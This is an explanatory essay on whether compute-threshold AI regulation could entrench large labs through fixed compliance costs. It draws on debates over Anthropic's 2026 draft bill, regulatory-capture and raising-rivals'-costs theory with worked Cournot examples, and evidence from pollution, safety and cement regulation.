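# Regulatory capture through AI compliance costs: fixed-cost theory and whether compute thresholds could shut out startups

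## What is the worry about AI rules and startups?

Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence apply only to companies that train very large models, and lawmakers commonly set the threshold by the amount of computing used in training. Developers above the threshold take on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or letting outsiders test the model. Critics argue that these laws will shield the largest AI companies from competition, because small companies will also reach the threshold, but without the lawyers and compliance staff that large ones employ. Defenders reply that no startup trains models at that scale, so startups won't bear the cost of complying.

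Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, summarized the critics' case in remarks that Ajit Jaokar reproduces in *Regulatory Capture*. Ng gave two reasons against tying reporting duties to a computation threshold. Computing keeps getting cheaper ("Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch"), so ever smaller companies will cross a fixed threshold. Governments also tend to add to reporting duties over time, as they have added to the tax code. Ng does not claim that startups are crossing the threshold now, so the defenders' reply about present-day training does not answer his objection. The first reason would fail if lawmakers raised the threshold as computing got cheaper, but whether they would is a guess about politics. The tax-code comparison is a less specific guess, because it is a reason to distrust any reporting duty, whoever bears it.

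In late 2026 the argument is about a compute threshold. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified third parties should test every model above such a threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. By October Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill along these lines. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), under the draft evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a lab and its models, the lab could pay the evaluators, and a federal judge would decide whether to stop a release.

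David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the draft bill treats any model above 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model and "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St. reprinted his post in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks also allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they reached only true frontier companies. Amodei has repeatedly stressed that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare. Their positions are closer than the tone suggests, and they disagree mostly about which companies are at the frontier.

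### Counting compute

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, which adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Training compute is the total count of those operations, measured in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic on numbers with decimal points. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed.) The figure 10²⁵ is a one followed by 25 zeros, or ten trillion trillion. Because each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP used one percent of the compute of a model trained with 10²⁷.

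A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains why lawmakers can use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. More compute generally means better performance, occasionally with surprising leaps, and more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has yet observed. Supporters of regulation welcomed the idea early. When a US executive order introduced such a threshold in 2023, the blog post *Reactions to the Executive Order* called it important and the correct move.

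But compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power spent on running it, neither of which counts as training compute, and that a threshold based on training compute may quickly go out of date. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that a threshold set too low puts relatively benign models under rules meant for ones that could cause mass casualties. Sacks and Ng fear this error, which would matter much less for competition if compliance were cheap or its cost shrank with the size of the company.

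### A bill that does not shrink with the company

Suppose a law requires every developer above the threshold to commission a yearly audit that costs a hypothetical $200,000. A company with $2 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on the audit, while a company with $200 billion would spend one dollar in every million. The audit is a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying a rule that hardly changes with the company's size or output. A variable compliance cost grows with output. If the law instead required a safety check on every user request, and the checks cost 2% of revenue, the small company would pay $40,000 and the large one $4 billion, so neither would gain an advantage.

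Actual rules mix the two, and few costs are perfectly fixed. A large company with a dozen models will pay more for auditing than a startup with one, but not a hundred thousand times more, which is the ratio of their revenues in the example.

Supporters of AI regulation accept this point as readily as opponents do. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, which is broadly sympathetic to regulation, grants that larger firms bear compliance costs more easily than startups, and suggests writing rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an article in the Kennedy School Review, a Harvard student journal, goes further and warns that giant technology firms may come to monopolize AI.

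It is harder to say how much this matters in practice, and the published figures need careful reading. Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports a calculation in which a 200 percent rise in fixed compliance costs cuts a startup's operating margin from 13 percent to minus 7 percent. If nothing else changes, this is possible only if the startup was already spending a tenth of its revenue on compliance. The article also cites a cost of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business, but that figure comes from California's privacy and cybersecurity requirements. Neither figure measures the cost of crossing a compute threshold.

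Critics often call such costs a barrier to entry. Economists have disagreed about that term since the 1950s, and the definition used can determine whether a cost counts as a barrier. Joe Bain, in 1956, meant an advantage that lets incumbents, the companies already established in a market, keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. The $200,000 audit is a barrier by this definition if it keeps newcomers out and lets incumbents charge more. George Stigler, in 1968, counted only costs that a newcomer must bear and existing firms do not. Because old and new companies both pay for the audit, it is not a barrier by his definition unless the law exempts models already on sale. Franklin Fisher proposed in 1979 to count whatever prevents entry that would have benefited society. Applying his definition to the audit requires first deciding whether the company it kept out would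 have done harm.

The most useful definition of a barrier to entry in a dispute about startups is the broadest one, which covers anything that makes it costly or impossible for a new company to enter a market. The price of computer chips is a barrier by this definition, so calling a rule a barrier is not necessarily a criticism of it.

### Effect, motive and agency capture

Critics call this regulatory capture, which means shaping rules, or the body that enforces them, to serve the regulated industry or part of it rather than the public. The idea owes much to Stigler's later theory of why industries want regulation. In arguments about AI, people tend to use the phrase for three separate claims: that a rule's costs fall harder on small firms (effect), that large firms seek the rule for that reason (motive), and that the body enforcing the rule comes to serve the large firms it oversees (agency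 capture).

Writers easily slip from the worry that rules favor incumbents to the worry that incumbents shape the rules. Jaokar's list of reasons why regulation favors incumbents includes both their ability to absorb compliance costs, which involves no scheming, and their influence over regulators, which might. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents, and also that companies like Google and Facebook will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. Both claims may be true, but evidence for one does not support the other.

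The effect does not depend on anyone's motives, so what people said in hearings has no bearing on whether it exists. A legislature could pass the audit requirement over the protests of every large lab, and the small company would still lose a tenth of its revenue. One could test the claim by comparing what companies of different sizes spend on compliance, and by checking whether fewer new companies enter a market after a rule takes effect than enter a similar market without the rule.

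A lab might lobby for a threshold in the hope of hurting smaller rivals, but fail because Congress sets it so high that only the lab and its peers cross it. Evidence of such a motive would come from drafts, lobbying records and internal messages, and it is hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote the October bill, and its spokesperson told Politico that the draft included "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as TechSpot relayed. A company would say this whether it wanted safety or an advantage. Its requests reveal more about its motive when safety and its own interest conflict.

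Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, makes nearly the opposite criticism of the same draft. Hashim calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal in Congress, and says it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The draft looks to Hashim like business interests winning out over safety. Sacks's complaint that the bill is too heavy for startups and Hashim's that it is too light on Anthropic could both be right, since a rule can create a lot of paperwork for small companies without restraining a large one much. But if Hashim is right, Anthropic wants lenient treatment for itself, which is a different motive from wanting to burden its rivals.

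Agency capture can occur even when nobody sought the rule to hurt competitors, and it often takes the form of leniency. Amodei wants AI regulation to follow the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of American airliners. The US Department of Transportation found that managers at that agency had let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections in 2006 and 2007, despite the concerns of the agency's own inspectors. This put passengers at risk, but it disadvantaged smaller airlines only to the extent that they had their own inspections done on time. Evidence of agency capture comes from waivers, enforcement records and the careers of officials, and it takes years to accumulate. There is very little of it for AI so far. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois,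 the oldest of which dates only from 2025.

A rule could be worth having even if all three claims are true of it. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions and that regulation is often "both ineffective and burdensome" as a result, but argues that the dangers now justify binding rules. Anthropic's draft would let the government block only models that could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Someone who believes such models are coming may accept fewer competitors in order to catch them. Dickinson would answer that legislatures cannot know enough about a fast-moving technology to make that tradeoff well, and that the general law of fraud, contract and injury already provides most of the protection needed. This disagreement is about the size of the danger and the competence of government, so studies of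 compliance costs can't settle it, though they can show how much competition the rules would sacrifice.

### Three companies called startups

Whether AI rules would impose costs on startups depends on which companies count as startups. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), describes how policymakers try to spare what the firm calls Little Tech by including thresholds based on compute, training cost or revenue in their proposals. The firm's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* argues that compute and training cost are poor ways to identify startups and that revenue may be a better guide. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has an obvious stake in the answer, but it is right that a small company can use a lot of compute, as a new lab may.

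A new lab that trains frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, is a startup by age. It may have few customers and almost no revenue, but it must have raised a great deal of money to train at that scale. A compute threshold applies to this company directly. The $200,000 audit looks huge compared with its revenue but may look trivial next to its spending on chips.

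Other companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data for a task such as legal drafting or reading X-rays. They often start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used to train the original model, so whether a compute threshold applies to these companies depends on whether the law adds the original developer's compute to their own.

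The third company trains no models and pays to build its product on someone else's. A compute threshold can affect it only indirectly, for instance if its supplier raises prices to cover compliance or a judge blocks the model it relies on. Rules on how people use AI are a greater threat to it, and the California privacy and cybersecurity costs that Fortune cites would fall on this company.

This makes Ng's alternative a problem for anyone whose main concern is startups in general. Ng would leave model training alone and regulate applications, with "stringent requirements" and even audits for products such as underwriting software, medical tools and chat services. The Carnegie Endowment observes that rules on use can hurt model developers only indirectly, by putting customers off. The rules fall directly on whoever sells or uses the product, and far more startups sell AI products than train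 large models. A small company selling medical software would face the fixed cost of an audit no matter how little computing power it had bought.

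## How can a company gain from a rule that raises its own costs?

The large company in the audit example pays $200,000 like everyone else, which is a small expense for it but still an expense. Two lines of economic research suggest that it could nonetheless gain from the rule. The first is about politics and explains why industries seek rules and why voters let them have them. The second, which began about a decade later, is about markets and explains when a cost that falls on every company leaves some of them richer.

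### What an industry wants from the state

*The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) treats regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries demand. Its best-known claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can use the state's coercive power to get money, control over the entry of new rivals, and legally enforced prices that stop its members from undercutting one another. It can also use that power to hinder substitutes and help complements. Butter producers, for example, want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

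Stigler asked why powerful industries rarely seek cash subsidies. At the time, the United States limited oil imports by quota. The quotas cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, and $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as much. But anyone who opened a refinery could have claimed a share of the cash, leaving less for the original refiners. American universities had this problem, because they won federal research money but never found a way to stop other universities from applying for it. An industry will therefore usually prefer control over who can enter the market, unless newcomers would have trouble adding to supply anyway.

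The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking companies fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 15,900 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously. Stigler also reported that federal deposit insurance, without which a new bank could hardly open, had cut entry into banking by 60 percent. He had earlier thought regulation mostly ineffective. Sam Peltzman, his student and later his colleague, is quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist recalling that he found, as a doctoral candidate, that deposit insurance had substantially reduced entry. Stigler told him to come back in six months "with the right answer".

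Voters put up with all this because each of them loses so little. Spread over some 200 million Americans, the oil quotas cost about $25 a head each year, too little to make it worth finding out how they worked. A refiner had millions at stake. Voters also can't vote on quotas alone, because they elect a representative to decide hundreds of questions. Stigler pointed out that a representative who refuses favors to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, and gains too little support from the voters who saved a few dollars on each refusal to make up for them. Industries with few companies also find it easier to organize. Every company benefits from a favorable law whether or not it helped pay for the lobbying, so each is tempted to let the others pay. Stigler conjectured that this temptation would be weaker in concentrated industries, which would therefore raise more money. But the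 smallest industries can't afford political influence at all unless they have some special advantage, such as being clustered in a thinly populated district.

Stigler found that small companies have more influence over regulation than their sales would give them in an ordinary market, because politicians care about the number of companies as well as their output. In 1959, for example, the government let the smallest refineries import oil equal to 11.4% of their daily input. The percentage fell with each step up in size, to 3.8% for the largest. Stigler thought this pattern was typical of industries with many companies. Exemptions for small AI developers are therefore roughly what he would have expected, and his article does not show that regulation always favors the largest companies.

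### Where the theory fails

The evidence in Stigler's article is thin. One of its two statistical tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were starting to lose freight to them. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the roads were better, and where the average railroad haul was longer, so that trucks competed less with trains. Stigler took the last result as a sign of the railroads' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay an innocent explanation, which is that states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. Stigler also mentions in passing that Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more, and so competed with the railroad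 between them. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for that rule, because the damage a truck does to a road doesn't depend on how many stations it serves.

Stigler's second test was whether states licensed an occupation earlier where it was larger and more urban. More than half the estimates were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner judged the economists' version of capture the most promising one, but found significant weaknesses in both its theory and its evidence.

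Carrigan and Coglianese also object that Stigler's "as a rule" exaggerates the power of business, which often fights costly regulation and loses. Within about a decade of his article, Congress and the agencies had removed much of the regulation that supposedly protected airline, trucking and telecommunications companies. They say Stigler also treats legislators and the officials who carry out their laws as one group, though the two answer to different people, and assumes that officials act only from selfish motives. An agency that inspects newcomers more often than established companies might be serving the established companies, or it might be sending its few inspectors where it knows least. Carrigan and Coglianese add that Stigler assumed, without showing it, that what is good for an industry is bad for the public, when a rule can be good for both.

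Peltzman had corrected part of the theory by 1976. *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* explains that the more a regulator gives an industry, the more opposition it provokes and the harder that opposition is to quiet. A regulator looking for support will therefore not give the industry everything. Decades later, Peltzman's essay for *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, distinguished between how a rule is created and how it operates. Industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did the labor laws of the New Deal and the environmental and safety laws of the 1970s, but once the regulation exists, they play a large part in deciding how it works.

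Peltzman saw firsthand how much even an established rule depends on circumstances. In 1971 he sat on a government committee that wanted more competition in trucking and railroads. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, summoned the committee's members to the White House and told them to drop the idea, because most representatives had truckers and a Teamsters local in their districts. Four years later, Ford was president, inflation was rising, and the government was dealing with a bankrupt railroad. He told his economic advisers to make the same reform their highest priority.

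If Peltzman is right, an AI law still needs watching after it passes. A statute may say only that developers must commission an adequate audit. Someone then has to keep deciding what counts as adequate, and the companies with the most at stake will be involved in those decisions.

In Lancieri and colleagues' collection, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects to the persistent habit of inferring a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. Stigler recommended this in 1975, but Carpenter calls it a logical error. For example, a drug regulator has more data on companies that have submitted many drugs before, so it may reasonably trust them more. Older companies will then have an easier time even though nobody set out to favor them.

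### Making life expensive for competitors

Stigler's theory explains why a company would want to keep rivals out. Licenses and quotas do this directly by forbidding rivals to sell, but an audit requirement only makes business more expensive. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a company can profit from that added expense.

Salop and Scheffman were looking for an alternative to predatory pricing, in which a large company sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. Economists had come to doubt that this happens often. The predator sells more units than its victim, so it loses money faster, and it can only hope to win the money back later. Raising a rival's costs works even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs sells less right away, and the predator can then raise its price or take the customers. The predator needs no large reserves,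 and the strategy may cost it very little. They gave the example of a compulsory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant company almost nothing.

One economic model has a dominant company, which sets the price, and many small ones, which accept it. Each small company keeps producing until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The dominant company serves the remaining demand. If a rule raises the small companies' cost of producing one more unit, they sell less at any given price, so the dominant company can charge more and still sell as much as before. It gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost does.

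Suppose the dominant company sells 1,000 units at $10 each, at an average cost of $8, for a profit of $2,000. A rule adds 50 cents to its average cost, but its rivals cut output so much that it can now sell the same 1,000 units at $11. Its profit rises to $2,500. If the rivals had cut output only enough to let it charge $10.30, its profit would have fallen to $1,800.

According to *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986), a dominant company is more likely to gain if the rule raises small companies' costs much more than its own, if customers have few alternatives, and if the small companies can't easily expand when the price goes up. In a famous case from American coal mining, a large producer allegedly encouraged the miners' union to demand higher wages from the whole industry. Large mines used more machinery, so the raise cost them less per ton than it cost small ones.

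Small companies may also profit from the rule if it raises the price by more than it raises their average costs. The rule then works more like a cartel than an attack on rivals. The price can even fall if the rule makes small companies quicker to respond to price changes. So a large company's gain from a costly rule does not prove that small companies lost by it, or that customers did.

### When everyone pays the same

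None of this quite fits a yearly audit, because the fee does not change what it costs to serve one more customer. The small companies that stay in the market therefore have no reason to sell less. A fixed cost can help the large company only if it makes a rival leave or stops one from entering.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that a company can gain from raising its rivals' fixed costs even when it pays as much as they do. They note that regulatory compliance costs typically do not depend on output, so lobbying for regulation is one way to do this.

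In a simple model, the price equals 20 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 8 to produce. Companies first decide whether to be in the market. Those in the market then choose how much to produce, each taking the others' output as given, which economists call Cournot competition. With n identical companies, each produces 12/(n + 1) units and earns a margin of 12/(n + 1) on each, so its gross profit, meaning profit before fixed costs, is (12/(n + 1))². Its net profit is gross profit minus the fixed cost.

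| Companies | Price | Gross profit of each | Net profit if the fixed cost is 6 | If it is 7 | If it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 36 | 30 | 29 | 27 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10.40 | 5.76 | −0.24 | −1.24 | −3.24 |

At a fixed cost of 6, the market has three companies and each nets 3. A fourth would lose money. If a new rule raises the fixed cost to 7, all three companies stay but each nets only 2, so they have good reason to oppose the rule. If the rule instead raises the cost to 9, three companies would net nothing, so one leaves. (Hviid and Olczak assume that a company which would only break even stays out.) The two remaining companies then net 7 each, more than twice what they made before the rule, even though their fixed costs are 50% higher. Their customers pay 12 instead of 11.

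The general result is Hviid and Olczak's Proposition 1. Suppose a market has free entry and a positive fixed cost, and one company can raise everyone's fixed cost just enough to push out one rival. If that company stays in the market, it is sure to profit as long as gross profit per company is a convex function of the number of companies, meaning that each departure adds more to each remaining company's gross profit than the one before. In the example, each survivor's gross profit rises by 3.24 when the market goes from four companies to three, by 7 from three to two, and by 20 from two to one.

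For the proof, let π(n) be each company's gross profit when there are n companies in the market, F the fixed cost, and n\* the number of companies at the start. Since no company wants to leave, π(n\*) is greater than F. Since no other company wants to enter, π(n\* + 1) is at most F. Each company's net profit at the start, π(n\*) − F, is therefore positive but no more than π(n\*) − π(n\* + 1).

Now raise the fixed cost to π(n\*). All n\* companies would net zero if they stayed, so one leaves, and each of the others nets π(n\* − 1) − π(n\*). This is certainly more than they had before if

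π(n\* − 1) − π(n\*) > π(n\*) − π(n\* + 1),

which is what convexity means. In the example, the left side is 16 − 9 = 7 and the right side is 9 − 5.76 = 3.24, while the companies were actually netting 3.

Free entry keeps profits low, so a small extra cost is enough to push one company out, and the survivors gain more from its departure than they lose to the extra cost. In most standard models of competition among a few companies, each company's profit is convex in the number of companies. When one leaves, fewer companies share the industry's profit, and weaker competition makes that profit larger.

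An extra cost per unit can also push a company out, but the survivors gain less than they would from a fixed cost. If every unit in the example cost 9 to produce instead of 8, each of the three companies would net about 1.56 and none would leave. Pushing one out would take an extra cost of about 2.20 per unit, and the two survivors would then net only about 4.67 each.

Whether a company in this market gains from a rule depends on how large the new fixed cost is. The company loses if the rule raises the cost to between 6 and 9, because all three companies stay. It gains if the cost is between 9 and 13 and it is one of the two that remain, since each then nets more than 3. It loses again between 13 and 16. At 16 a second company leaves, and the last one nets 20. The same company could therefore sincerely oppose a light rule, support a heavier one and oppose one heavier still, without changing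 its views on safety.

### What has to be true for this to work

A company gains from a higher fixed cost only if the cost pushes a rival out or keeps one from entering. Otherwise it just lowers every company's profit, as the rise from 6 to 7 does.

The rule must also apply to the rival. Suppose a legislature raises the fixed cost of two incumbents by 2 and exempts a third company. The incumbents net 1 each, and the exempt company still nets 3. If defenders of compute thresholds are right that no startup trains models above the threshold, and this stays true, a threshold puts large AI companies in the position of the two incumbents.

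The rival does not have to exist yet. Suppose the only two companies in a market each make a profit of 10, and a third will be ready to enter next year, which would cut their profits to 3 each. A rule that raises the fixed cost from 6 to 9 would keep the third company out and leave the other two with 7 each. If they ask for the rule, they appear public-spirited because it costs each of them 3 this year, but they will each be 4 better off next year than they would have been without it. This version of the argument applies to Ng's worry about cheaper computing, which concerns companies that will cross the threshold later. Hviid and Olczak warn officials to watch for companies that argue against their own narrow interests, because they may gain from having fewer competitors. But a company that really fears the technology would argue the same way.

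The company that seeks the rule must survive it, but the companies in the example are identical, so the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them leaves. Hviid and Olczak resolve this by asking what the rivals would infer. A company that raised everyone's costs and then left would have done better to do nothing, so its rivals conclude that it intends to stay and that one of them has to go. By this reasoning, a company can even drive out a more efficient one. Suppose two companies share the example's market and have no fixed costs. If their unit costs are 8.50 and 7.50, the less efficient company nets 12.25. It would net 12.81 if it raised the fixed cost for both to 20.25 and drove out its rival.

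This is the least convincing part of the argument. If the more efficient rival refuses to leave, it breaks even, while the company that raised the cost loses 8. The threat works only if the rivals are very sure of each other's reasoning. In most real markets, the company with the smallest gross profit will run out of money first. That is usually a small company, so a large one can seek such a rule with some confidence.

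Proposition 1 also depends on free entry, which may be a poor fit for AI. Suppose the fixed cost is only 1, and a fourth company stays out because it can't get chips. The three companies in the market net 8 each. Pushing one of them out still means raising the fixed cost to 9, and the two survivors would then net 7 each, less than before. When something other than the fixed cost keeps newcomers out, the existing companies may be so profitable that a fixed cost high enough to push one out would leave the survivors worse off.

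Companies that have already spent their money are also hard to drive out. The model includes only costs that a company can avoid by leaving, but a lab can't fully recover what it has spent on training an AI model. If 4 of the fixed cost of 6 were unrecoverable, the third company would stay until the rule added 7, and by then the two survivors would net 3 each, the same as before the rule. A newcomer hasn't spent anything yet, so a fixed compliance cost can keep it out far more easily than it can drive out an established company. Hviid and Olczak mention that companies with large sunk costs may instead all stay and compete less fiercely, in which case customers would pay more even though no company had left.

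### Who gains and who loses

When the fixed cost rises from 6 to 9 in the example, the two surviving companies gain 4 each and the third loses 3. Customers lose 8.5 in total, because they pay 1 more on each of the 8 units they still buy and miss out on 0.5 of benefit from the unit they no longer buy. The losses come to 11.5 and the gains to 8, so the market as a whole is worse off by 3.5. The loss would be larger if the third company's fixed costs had not ended when it left the market.

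Stigler's theory of regulation explains how such a rule could pass anyway. Two companies would gain 4 each, while the customers' loss of 8.5 may be spread over millions of people, leaving each with little reason to fight the rule. The third company has good reason to object, but it can't lobby if it is a startup that nobody has founded yet.

But Hviid and Olczak set out to study how a cost affects competition, so their model treats the audits as pure expense and leaves out any benefit to the public. If the audits prevented accidents that would have cost the public 10, the rule would be worth having by this arithmetic, even if the two surviving companies had lobbied for it only to drive out the third. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, makes this point in Lancieri and colleagues' collection. He writes that companies do seek rules to stop competitors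 from underselling them, but that we can't tell whether those rules make society worse off without estimating their costs and benefits.

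## Have fixed compliance costs hurt small firms in other industries?

Hviid and Olczak's argument shows that a fixed cost can reduce the number of firms in a market, but not how often this happens or how much it matters. Most of the evidence comes from American rules on pollution, workplace safety and banking.

### Small factories in the 1970s

Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970 and a major water pollution law in 1972. About a decade later, Pashigian's *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation* compared the 20 manufacturing industries that spent the most on pollution control, such as copper and cement, with the 20 that spent the least, such as jewelry and book publishing. In the high-spending industries, small plants' market share rose from 25% in 1958 to 30% in 1972, then fell back to 25% by 1977, while small plants in the low-spending industries increased their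 share. The high-spending industries grew faster than the others from 1972 to 1977, yet they ended up with 6% fewer plants.

After allowing for changes in energy prices and workplace safety rules in the 1970s, Pashigian estimated that small plants would have had 32% of the market in the dirty industries in 1977 without environmental rules. But he counted plants rather than companies, and a small plant may belong to a large company. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also set stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones, so some small plants may have suffered because they were new rather than small.

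*Predation through Regulation* (Bartel and Thomas, 1985) distinguishes two ways a rule can favor some companies over others. A compliance asymmetry exists when obeying the rule costs one company more per unit of output than another, as with the $200,000 audit, even though the government enforces it equally against both. An enforcement asymmetry exists when the government enforces the rule more strictly against some companies than others. An exemption for small companies could correct a compliance asymmetry, but correcting an enforcement asymmetry requires changing which companies inspectors visit.

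Bartel and Thomas studied pay and profits in American manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978. To measure pollution regulation, they used census figures on each industry's spending on pollution control. Comparable figures for workplace safety hardly existed, so they used fines imposed by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) instead. They then tested whether the effect of regulation depended on an industry's average plant size, how unionized it was, and how much of it was in the Northeast and Midwest. They expected safety rules to help unionized plants, which were already fairly safe, by mainly burdening their nonunion competitors.

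Regulation was associated with lower pay in industries with small, nonunion plants in the South and West, and with higher pay in industries with large, unionized plants in the North. The results for profits were much weaker. Larger plants had an advantage, but it stopped growing at about 205 employees. For an industry with average unionization and location, Bartel and Thomas calculated that the total effect on profits was negative at all four plant sizes they tested, from zero to the largest in their data. Size alone therefore seems to have reduced the harm without producing a gain, though profits did rise in the most unionized and most northern industries. Bartel and Thomas admitted that their profit data were poor, and suggested that workers may have taken most of the gains as pay.

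They also could not say how much of the advantage came from each asymmetry. In a separate test, they found that OSHA carried out more inspections per worker where plants were small, but this difference had almost disappeared by 1978. The difference arose partly because one visit to a plant with 20 workers counts for ten times as much per worker as a visit to a plant with 200. Their data are also limited to industry averages, so they inferred that large companies gained at the expense of small ones but did not observe it in any company's accounts.

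### Cement plants that nobody built

Data on existing plants can't show how many more would have opened without the rules. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) addresses this question for American cement. Cement is cheap, heavy and hard to store, so plants sell mostly to nearby customers, and the median local market has only four companies. In 1990, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require operating permits for all major polluters, and anyone building a new cement plant also had to pay for a separate environmental certification. The EPA took 12 years to finish the new emission limits, and during that time the cost of making a ton of cement hardly changed. Ryan could therefore look for an effect on entry while production costs were nearly constant.

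Companies entered a local cement market 15 times between 1980 and 1990, but only four times in the rest of the 1990s. American cement consumption grew by more than a quarter between 1990 and 1998, so weak demand doesn't explain the drop.

Ryan had no direct data on the cost of entry, so he inferred it from companies' behavior. He first estimated how companies acted in different circumstances, such as how likely a newcomer was to enter a market given the capacity of its existing plants. He then calculated the profit a newcomer could expect, and looked for the range of entry costs that would make the observed behavior sensible. If companies stayed out even when entry looked very profitable, it must usually have been expensive. He estimated that the average cost of entry rose by 22% after 1990, from about $183 million to $223 million.

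Finally, Ryan simulated local markets with the old and the new entry costs. One simulation started with two incumbents and two possible entrants and ran for 200 periods. Four companies were active in 132 periods with the old costs, but in only 78 with the new ones. Customers lost about $63 million, while the larger incumbent gained about $33 million, or 6% of its profits. Industry estimates put the cost of an operating permit at $5 million to $10 million, so this company would have gained much more than it paid for its permit. In a simulation that started with no companies, total profits fell because every company had to pay the higher entry cost.

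The main weakness is that Ryan compared the years before 1990 with the years after. The law applied across the country, so no American cement market was exempt to serve as a comparison. The entry cost he inferred rose by about $40 million, at least four times what industry sources said the new certification would cost. Delays and legal risk might explain the difference, but so might anything else that discouraged new plants in the 1990s. His estimate of the larger incumbent's gain is also imprecise, with a standard error of $19 million. Ryan left out the benefits of cleaner air, so he did not judge whether the law was worth having.

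Only newcomers had to pay for the extra certification, so it was a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition. An audit that every developer must commission is different because incumbents pay for it too. A large cement plant cost about $350 million to build, so the newcomers were not small companies. Ryan's results are therefore evidence that a one-time regulatory cost can protect incumbents, but they provide little evidence about how such costs affect small companies.

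### Which companies spend the most on compliance?

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured compliance work across nearly the whole private economy. They used a government database that describes occupations through 19,636 tasks, identified 829 of those tasks as related to regulation, and estimated how much of each occupation's work is compliance. The figure for compliance officers was 34%, because they also do other work. They then applied these estimates to government survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. Their measure, RegIndex, is the share of a company's wage bill that pays for compliance work. For example, if a company has ten employees on equal pay, and one is a compliance officer while the others do no compliance work, its RegIndex is 3.4%.

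The average company spent 1.3% of its wage bill on compliance, or 3.3% by a broader definition that includes work on taxes. The share rose with company size up to around 500 employees, then fell. At its peak, it was about 47% higher than at the smallest companies and 18% higher than at the largest. The 47% gap amounts to only a little more than half a percentage point of the wage bill.

If compliance had only a fixed cost, that cost would always fall as a share of wages as companies grew. The share can rise at first if the law exempts small companies. Suppose a rule costs $100,000 a year to obey but applies only to companies with at least 100 employees, and every employee earns $50,000. A company with 99 employees spends nothing on compliance. At 100 employees, the cost is 2% of the wage bill, and at 10,000 employees it is 0.02%. Many actual rules start to apply at different sizes, so the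 average share rises gradually as companies grow and more rules cover them. It falls once most of the rules apply and companies can spread the cost over more employees.

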